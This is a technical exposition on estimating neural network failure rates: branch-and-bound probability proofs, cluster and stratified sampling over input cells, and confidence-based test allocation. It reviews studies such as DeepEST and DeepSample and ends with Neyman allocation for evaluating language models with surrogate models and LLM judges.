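Halving the side length of the boxes halves the undecided share. Only undecided boxes need further splitting, but their number grows from 4 to 8 to 16. With d inputs, the boundary between the labels has d − 1 dimensions, so each halving multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about 2^(d − 1). That factor is 512 with 10 inputs, and images have far more inputs, so this approach is impractical for them.

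*BaB-prob* (2025) splits on the network's internal units instead. A unit such as u equals the number inside its maximum, called the *preactivation*, or zero if that number is negative. Once the signs of the preactivations are known, the tiny network is a linear formula. Where a is at least b, the score is 0.5 − a + b, and the green inputs form a triangle with an area of 0.125. The case where b is larger is symmetric, so two branches give the exact answer, 1 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.75.

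For larger networks, the algorithm works with bounds:

1. It calculates linear functions that bound the network's output from below and above, and uses them to bound the probability of the required property.
2. If the lower bound on the probability reaches the required threshold, it returns "true". If the upper bound is below the threshold, it returns "false".
3. Otherwise it takes one branch and splits it in two according to the sign of a chosen preactivation.
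4. It recalculates the bounds for both new branches, combines them with those for the other branches and returns to step 2.

Splitting on the signs of units avoids cutting every input dimension, but m units with unsettled signs can produce up to 2^m combinations, so a difficult problem may still need a very large number of branches.

The upper bound on a cell's failure probability can replace the sampled estimate of θ_i in the weighted sum. It needs no confidence level because it involves no sampling. It depends on the input distribution that the assessor supplies and, like a proof of constant output, on the true label.

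### How much effort a proof is worth

Time used for analysis could have gone into more random tests. The idealized systematic method described earlier takes one input from each homogeneous subdomain. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) calculate how long this method's analysis can take before random testing becomes more efficient.

A method achieves a "degree of confidence" x when the subdomains it has tested contain a share x of all inputs. Random testing takes one unit of time per test. The systematic method tests the subdomains in random order and takes c units per test, including the analysis.

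With k subdomains of equal size, the systematic method reaches x after xkc units of time. By then random testing has covered about 1 − e^(−xc) of the inputs. The two methods tie when this equals x, so the most the systematic method can afford is

c = −ln(1 − x)/x

This is 2.6 for 90% of inputs and 4.65 for 99%. For subdomains of any size, Böhme and Paul derive an approximate upper limit:

c ≤ 1/(e·x(1 − x))

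| Share of inputs covered, x | Upper limit on c |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4.1 |
| 99% | 37 |
| 99.99% | about 3,700 |

For example, if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic method that aims to cover 90% of inputs is less efficient than random testing when it takes more than 41 milliseconds per test.

Böhme and Paul also simulated programs with 1,000 subdomains and four different distributions of sizes. At 99%, the break-even value of c was never more than 7 units per test, so they conclude that the limit of 37 is not tight. But c does reach 37 when one subdomain holds 97.3% of the inputs and a very large number of equal, tiny ones share the rest, because random testing keeps sampling the big subdomain. A tester who knew the sizes would do better than either method by starting with the big subdomain, which covers 97.3% of the inputs in one test.

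Ordinary testers can't measure this degree of confidence, because they don't know whether their subdomains are homogeneous. Proved cells provide that knowledge, if the true labels are also constant. The tester may need only a claim about the failure rate, however, and such a claim is often much easier to support by random testing. Proving a cell of weight w_i replaces about

3w_i/θ_target

random tests at 95% confidence, so it saves effort only if the proof and the label together take less effort than those tests.

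An average cell in the Siemens square has a weight of 1/62,500, so proving it replaces only about half a test when the target is one failure in 10,000. If a person takes a minute to judge an output, proving and labeling the cell is worthwhile only if the two together take less than about 29 seconds of comparable effort. For a target of one in a million, proving the same cell replaces about 48 tests. Proving a cell that receives 1% of use replaces about 300 tests even at the easier target, so the most heavily used cells justify the longest proofs.

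Finding failures calls for the opposite priority, which is to analyze the subdomains that random tests have missed. In Böhme and Paul's most uneven simulation, where most subdomains were tiny and errors were more likely in small ones, random testing found fewer than 3 of 20 errors in 10,000 tests. The systematic method could take up to 100 times as long per test and still find as many in the same time. They propose a hybrid that starts with random testing and switches to the systematic method once the expected wait for a new subdomain is longer than one systematic test. With equal subdomains and systematic tests that take five times as long as random ones, it switches after random testing has reached 80% of the subdomains.

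## How should tests be spread over a neural network's cells?

Without good evidence about where the network fails, a tester should give each cell tests in proportion to how often its inputs occur in use. A network usually has far more cells than the tester has tests, so the tester can draw inputs from the operational profile, or merge the cells into a few groups and sample each in proportion to its share of use. Grouping inputs by a warning sign, such as the network's low confidence in its answer, can cut the number of labelled tests needed by more than half. But if the tester moves most tests to the inputs the sign flags and the sign is wrong, the variance of the estimate can triple.

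### More cells than tests

Suppose a network has d inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Cutting each range into pieces of length ε produces

(1/ε)^d

cells. With ε = 0.004 there are 62,500 cells for two inputs, 15.6 million for three and 3.9 billion for four. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and cutting each pixel's range just in half gives 2^784 cells, or about 10^236. Most of them will never receive an input. Dong and colleagues note that once cells are small, only a small share correspond to physically plausible images, and any one application will meet fewer still.

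Exact proportional sampling needs at least one test in every cell, which is impossible here. The tester can instead draw a cell with probability w_i and then draw an input from it as users would. Such a test fails with probability Σ w_i θ_i, which is θ, so this is random testing in two steps and the cells do not affect the result. If 62,500 cells have equal weight, the chance that at least two of 100 tests land in the same cell is only about 8%.

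Merging cells restores the proportional guarantee. If use is spread evenly over the Siemens square, the tester can divide it into 100 blocks of 25 by 25 cells and run one test in each. For the network whose dividing line is five cells out of place, which mislabels a strip covering 2% of the square, 100 random tests find a failure with probability 0.87 and estimate the failure rate with a standard deviation of 0.0140. One test per block raises the probability to 0.89 and lowers the standard deviation to 0.0126.

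Dividing the input space into blocks doesn't help with images. Cutting each of d inputs once makes 2^d blocks, so 100 tests, with at least one in each block, are enough to cut only six of an image's 784 pixels. Useful groups have to be based on something other than position in the input space.

### Many copies of one input

Running a network takes milliseconds, while labelling an input may take a person a minute. If the true label is constant within a cell, a person can label one input and reuse that label for any number of slightly altered copies in that cell. Zhao and colleagues describe their model as a way to enlarge the test set with new cases around "seed" points, and they consider the result more trustworthy partly because it includes more tests.

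Survey statisticians call this *cluster sampling*. The tester draws c cells by weight and then m inputs in each. Two quantities determine the variance:

B = Σ w_i (θ_i − θ)²

W = Σ w_i θ_i(1 − θ_i)

B measures how much the cells differ from each other, W measures how much results vary inside a cell, and together they equal θ(1 − θ). The share of failures in one drawn cell varies because of which cell the tester drew, which contributes B, and because of which inputs the tester drew inside it, which contributes W/m. Averaging over c independent cells gives

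Var_cluster = B/c + W/(cm)

Adding copies reduces only the second term. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimate for four networks, each with θ = 0.01, when the tester samples 1,000 cells.

| Where the failures lie | 1 copy per cell | 10 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of cells fail on every input | 0.0031 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |
| 2% of cells fail on half their inputs | 0.0031 | 0.0023 | 0.0022 |
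| 10% of cells fail on a tenth of their inputs | 0.0031 | 0.0013 | 0.0009 |
| Every cell fails on 1% of its inputs | 0.0031 | 0.0010 | 0.00003 |

In the first row, 10 million runs are worth no more than 1,000 random tests. A tester who treated the runs as independent would report a standard deviation of 0.00003, which is 100 times too small. If all 10 million runs pass, the 95% upper bound on θ is 0.003, the same as for 1,000 random tests, but treating the runs as independent would give 0.0000003.

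A locally robust network is close to the first row, so the more robust the network, the less the copies add.

If labelling a cell takes L units of effort and one run takes r, the best number of copies is √(WL/(Br)). With a minute per label and 10 milliseconds per run, that is about 78 copies in the second row and 245 in the third. In the first row, one copy is enough.

A valid standard deviation is easy to calculate when the tester has drawn the cells by weight. The variance of the c cell results, divided by c, already includes both the variation between cells and the uncertainty within them. Dong and colleagues use a similar calculation for images, assuming that most of the uncertainty comes from which regions they drew. But they weight the regions unequally, and their formula divides by k − 1, where k is the number of regions, regardless of the weights. If one region held half the total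 weight, half of the estimate would depend on that region no matter how many others they added. For MNIST they report very uneven weights, an unstable variance and a loose upper bound.

### Testing only the heaviest cells

Zhao and colleagues' shortcut of testing only the most used cells, which together cover, say, 99% of use, requires assuming a failure rate for the remaining cells. They allow either the worst case, a failure rate of 1, or an average taken from the tested cells.

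The average rule can be badly wrong. In the four-subdomain example, the three heaviest subdomains cover 99% of use. In case one they fail on 0.11% of their inputs, so the average rule gives an estimate of 0.0011 when the true rate is 0.0061. Assuming the worst gives 0.0111, nearly twice the true rate. In case two the average rule gives 0.0062, which is almost right. The tester cannot determine which case holds by running more tests in the heavy subdomains.

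Examining only the heaviest cells gives up an unbiased estimate. The tester can restore it by also drawing a small random sample of n tests from the remaining cells, in proportion to their weight. If the heaviest cells cover a share C of use, the standard deviation that the remaining cells add is at most (1 − C)/(2√n). With C = 0.99 and 100 tests, that is 0.0005.

For MNIST, Zhao and colleagues tested the 170,000 most heavily used cells of an 8-dimensional compressed space, at 0.43 seconds each, or about 20 hours. For CIFAR-10 they tested 23,000 cells at 6.74 seconds each, or about 43 hours. They do not report what share of use these cells covered, so the share left untested is unknown.

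Concentrating on heavy cells makes more sense when the aim is repair, as in Li and Malaiya's advice for small budgets.

### An average over cells, or a claim about every cell

Because θ is an average, it can be low even if some cells always fail. Ruling out such cells takes far more tests, as the table shows for 62,500 equally weighted cells and 99% confidence.

| Claim | Passing tests needed |
|---|---|
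| The failure rate averaged over all cells is at most 0.001 | 4,603 |
| The failure rate in every cell is at most 0.001 | 288 million |
| The chance that a failure is hiding in any cell is at most 0.001 (Hamlet and Taylor's defect model) | 18 trillion |

The second claim requires 4,603 tests in each cell. This number doesn't grow with the number of cells, because a network that breaks the claim in even one cell has less than a 1% chance of passing that cell's tests.

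In the defect model, each of the 62,500 cells must meet

p = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^(1/62,500)

which is about 1.6 in 100 million. Each cell then needs about 290 million tests. At a millisecond per run, the whole square would take about 570 years, compared with 80 hours for the second claim and five seconds for the first. The objection to the defect model's two uses of p applies here too, so the 18 trillion is less a requirement than a sign that this claim calls for proofs instead of samples.

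Few applications need a strong claim about every cell. A tester who is worried about particular inputs, such as red lights in fog, can test the cells around them heavily and sample the others in proportion to their weight.

### Grouping inputs by a warning sign

A classifier usually gives each possible label a score, and the scores add up to 1. The highest score is the network's *confidence* in its answer. A tester can sort a large set of recorded inputs into groups by confidence without labelling any of them, which is useful if the network fails more often when its confidence is low. Each group's weight is its share of the records.

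A sign has to predict failure well for splitting on it to reduce the variance much. Suppose a network fails on 10% of inputs, and a sign splits the inputs into two equal halves with failure rates of 2% and 18%. By the variance formulas, proportional sampling of the halves reduces the variance by only 7%. Neyman allocation, which puts more tests in the worse half, reduces it by 24%.

Finer groups help a little. A lemma in *Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026), a paper on searching for small network designs, shows that splitting groups further cannot reduce the variance that grouping removes. The test budget limits how fine the groups can be, because each group needs at least one test, and at least two to measure the variation inside it.

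### When confidence misled

Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, tried confidence groups on MNIST digit classifiers as a way to estimate a network's accuracy in use from few labels. Their motivating example was a hospital that might need a biopsy to label one scan correctly. They split the images into the 80% with the highest confidence, the next 10% and the lowest 10%, and gave these groups 20%, 40% and 40% of the tests. For each sample size from 35 to 180, they repeated the estimate 50 times and compared its variance with that of random sampling.

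On three normally trained networks, the variance was 0.38, 0.37 and 0.20 times that of random sampling. Li and colleagues then trained three networks on data with two labels swapped, such as 8 and 0, and tested them on correctly labelled images. Accuracy fell to between 77% and 80%, and the variance rose to 3.3, 3.8 and 2.9 times that of random sampling.

A network that has learned to call every 8 a 0 presumably does so with confidence, which puts the failures in the group with 80% of the images and only 20% of the tests. Even a sign that carries no information would do about as much damage. If all three groups fail equally often, the variance relative to random sampling is

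0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25

The allocation causes this loss, and the grouping alone would have caused none. The next table shows the relative variance for a network that fails on 3% of inputs, under three assumptions about where the failures lie.

| Share of tests in the three groups | All failures in the least confident tenth | Equal failure rates | All failures in the most confident 80% |
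|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% (proportional) | 0.72 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 20%, 40%, 40% (Li and colleagues) | 0.18 | 3.25 | 3.97 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% (halfway between) | 0.29 | 1.36 | 1.59 |

The halfway rule allocates half the tests proportionally and half by the sign. Every group gets at least half its proportional number of tests, so the variance is at most twice that of random sampling. The rule keeps most of the gain when the sign is good, and it limits how much the upper bound on θ loosens when no test fails. After 100 passing tests, the 95% upper bound is 0.030 for the proportional rule, 0.047 for the halfway rule and 0.11 for Li and colleagues' rule.

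Li and colleagues preferred another method, cross-entropy sampling. It starts with 30 random inputs. At each step it draws 300 random sets of five inputs and adds the set that makes the sample most like the whole dataset, judged by the outputs of the network's last hidden layer (the one just before the answer). In 20 experiments on digits, steering angles and photographs, including the networks with swapped labels, the variance was 0.38 to 0.71 times that of random sampling. This consistent improvement would be expected from the classical theory, because the method imitates the data rather than favouring suspicious inputs, and so resembles proportional sampling.

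### Looking for failures while estimating accuracy

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, tried to find many failures and estimate accuracy with the same tests. Their method, DeepEST, is a form of suspicion testing that uses a formula to decide which inputs are suspicious. It draws the first input at random. Each later draw has an 80% chance of favouring suspicious inputs, guided by the inputs already chosen, and is otherwise random. DeepEST weights each result in inverse proportion to its input's chance of selection to keep the estimate unbiased.

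The experiments covered five combinations of network and dataset, with 200 tests and 30 repetitions each. One version of DeepEST used confidence as its sign of a likely error, and another combined confidence with a measure of how unlike the training data an input looks to the network. The last two columns give precision relative to random sampling, where 2 means half the average squared error of random sampling.

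| Network and data | Accuracy | Failures found, random | Failures found, confidence | Relative precision, confidence | Relative precision, combined sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 99.1% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 98.7% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 0.63 | 16.8 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 80.7% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
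| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 70.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Steering tests by confidence found 2 to 24 times as many failures as random sampling, but its estimates were less precise on all five networks. With 30 repetitions, chance alone can produce precision ratios from roughly 0.5 to 2, so the loss of precision is clear only on the last two networks. The combined sign gave clearly more precise estimates than random sampling on the first three networks and no clear difference on the other two. It found fewer failures than confidence alone, but always more than random sampling.

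Both results fit the theory. Detection improves when more tests go where failures are common, but an estimate becomes less precise if some failures lie where few tests go. On the CIFAR-100 network, Guerriero and colleagues found that even confident answers had a high chance of being wrong. Because a fifth of the draws are random, every input has at least a fifth of the chance of selection it would have under random sampling, so a failure that the sign missed can get up to five times its usual weight in the estimate. If the sign missed every failure, the variance would be about five times that of random sampling, for a relative precision of 0.2. The VGG16 results of 0.14 and 0.30 are close to that.

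Guerriero and colleagues also ran cross-entropy sampling on the same five networks. Its precision relative to random sampling was 0.89, 2.5, 1.05, 0.91 and 0.83. Li and colleagues reported that the method needs about half as many labels as random sampling, which corresponds to a ratio of about 2. The method reached that ratio on only one of the five networks.

### Eight methods compared

In *DeepSample*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) compared eight ways of choosing tests on 11 networks, nine that classified images and two that predicted steering angles for a car. They used five budgets from 50 to 800 tests and repeated each setting 30 times, for a total of 33,000 runs.

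The methods that use groups divide the unlabelled inputs into ten groups by an indicator such as confidence. The stratified method applies Neyman allocation, using the spread of the indicator in each group in place of the unknown spread of failures. Another method picks a group with probability proportional to the total suspicion in it, then picks an input from that group at random.

Six of the eight methods estimated accuracy about equally well, while DeepEST and the method that picks a group first did worse. The stratified method was among the best three in 22 of 24 comparisons, and plain random sampling in 12. These counts exaggerate the difference, because the 24 comparisons reuse the same runs and, as Guerriero and colleagues point out, the best three methods may differ by a negligible amount. The example with failure rates of 2% and 18% would lead us to expect a modest gain.

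The methods differed more in how many failures they found. On the MNIST networks, with 200 tests and confidence as the sign, random sampling found an average of 14.6 failures, the stratified method 38.4, the method that picks a group first 69.5, and DeepEST 80.5.

The method that picks a group first gives poor estimates because the network sometimes fails on inputs it is confident about. Suppose a group holds 90% of the inputs but, because the network is confident about them, only 5% of the total suspicion. The method then picks the group for only 5% of tests, and each failure it finds there counts 0.90/0.05 = 18 times. One such failure in 200 tests adds 18/200 = 0.09 to the estimated failure rate. Guerriero and colleagues saw these jumps whenever the method found a failure with a misleading sign. When the method used confidence as the sign, its median error was in line with that of the other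 methods, but a few estimates were far off. In three cases its error was smaller with 50 tests than with 800.

Using confidence as the sign exposed the most failures in 243 of 270 image-classification settings, while using a distance from the training data more often gave the most accurate estimates. Guerriero and colleagues fixed the number of groups at ten after a small trial on only MNIST, so a different number might suit the other datasets better.

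### Grouping the questions for language models

Evaluators of language models face the same problem, since a person may have to judge each answer. They group their inputs, which are questions, by topic, skill tested or expected difficulty.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses a second model, the surrogate, to estimate where the tested model's results will vary most. With 70 labels, the average squared error was up to 28% lower than with uniform sampling. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3.5 model served as the surrogate for the 9-billion-parameter version, and 144 labels matched uniform sampling with 200. The paper reports gains on every benchmark it tried and results close to true Neyman allocation. The same questions are probably hard for two models from one family, so this pair is a favourable case. A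 surrogate that was confident on the questions the tested model got wrong would cause the problem Li and colleagues saw with swapped labels.

*ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese language models, estimates the spread from the tested model itself. It runs 5% of the questions in each skill area as a pilot, then applies Neyman allocation and asks fewer questions in areas where the model's results are stable. The classical risk is that the pilot finds no failures in an area that has some. If an area has 1,000 questions and the model fails 1% of them, it passes all 50 pilot questions about 60% of the time, and the area wrongly looks perfectly stable.

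Another approach has a language model judge every answer and people review only some of them, to correct for its mistakes. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) considers two groups of answers. In one, the judge's scores account for 80% of the variation in human ratings, and in the other for 10%. Reviewing the second group more heavily saves up to 12.9% of the human reviews, compared with reviewing both at the same rate. Neyman allocation gives the same figure. The spread left for people to measure is √0.2 in one group and √0.9 in the other, and for two groups with spreads a and b the largest possible saving over proportional sampling is

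((b − a)/(b + a))²

which is 0.129 here. The saving reaches this maximum when the group that the judge predicts well holds 68% of the answers. Even a judge that is very good on one group and nearly useless on the other therefore saves only about one review in eight. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) studies the same question for documents that a language model has coded, and derives formulas for when grouping beats a simple random sample.

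Evaluations of search engines have shown much larger gains. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) describes a system in which a language model labels how relevant search results are, and evaluators sample the queries by topic. The paper reports that this reduced the smallest difference a test can detect between two versions of the search engine by a factor of about ten. *Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search* (2026) reports a factor of six with a similar design. The smallest detectable difference is proportional to the standard deviation, so grouping alone would have to cut the variance by a factor of 36, or 97%, to achieve a factor of six. Both papers say that grouping queries was impractical when people did the labelling, because it took too many queries, so much of the gain probably comes from larger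 samples. More machine labels do not correct the model's mistakes, which affect the estimate in the same way as wrong labels in proved cells.
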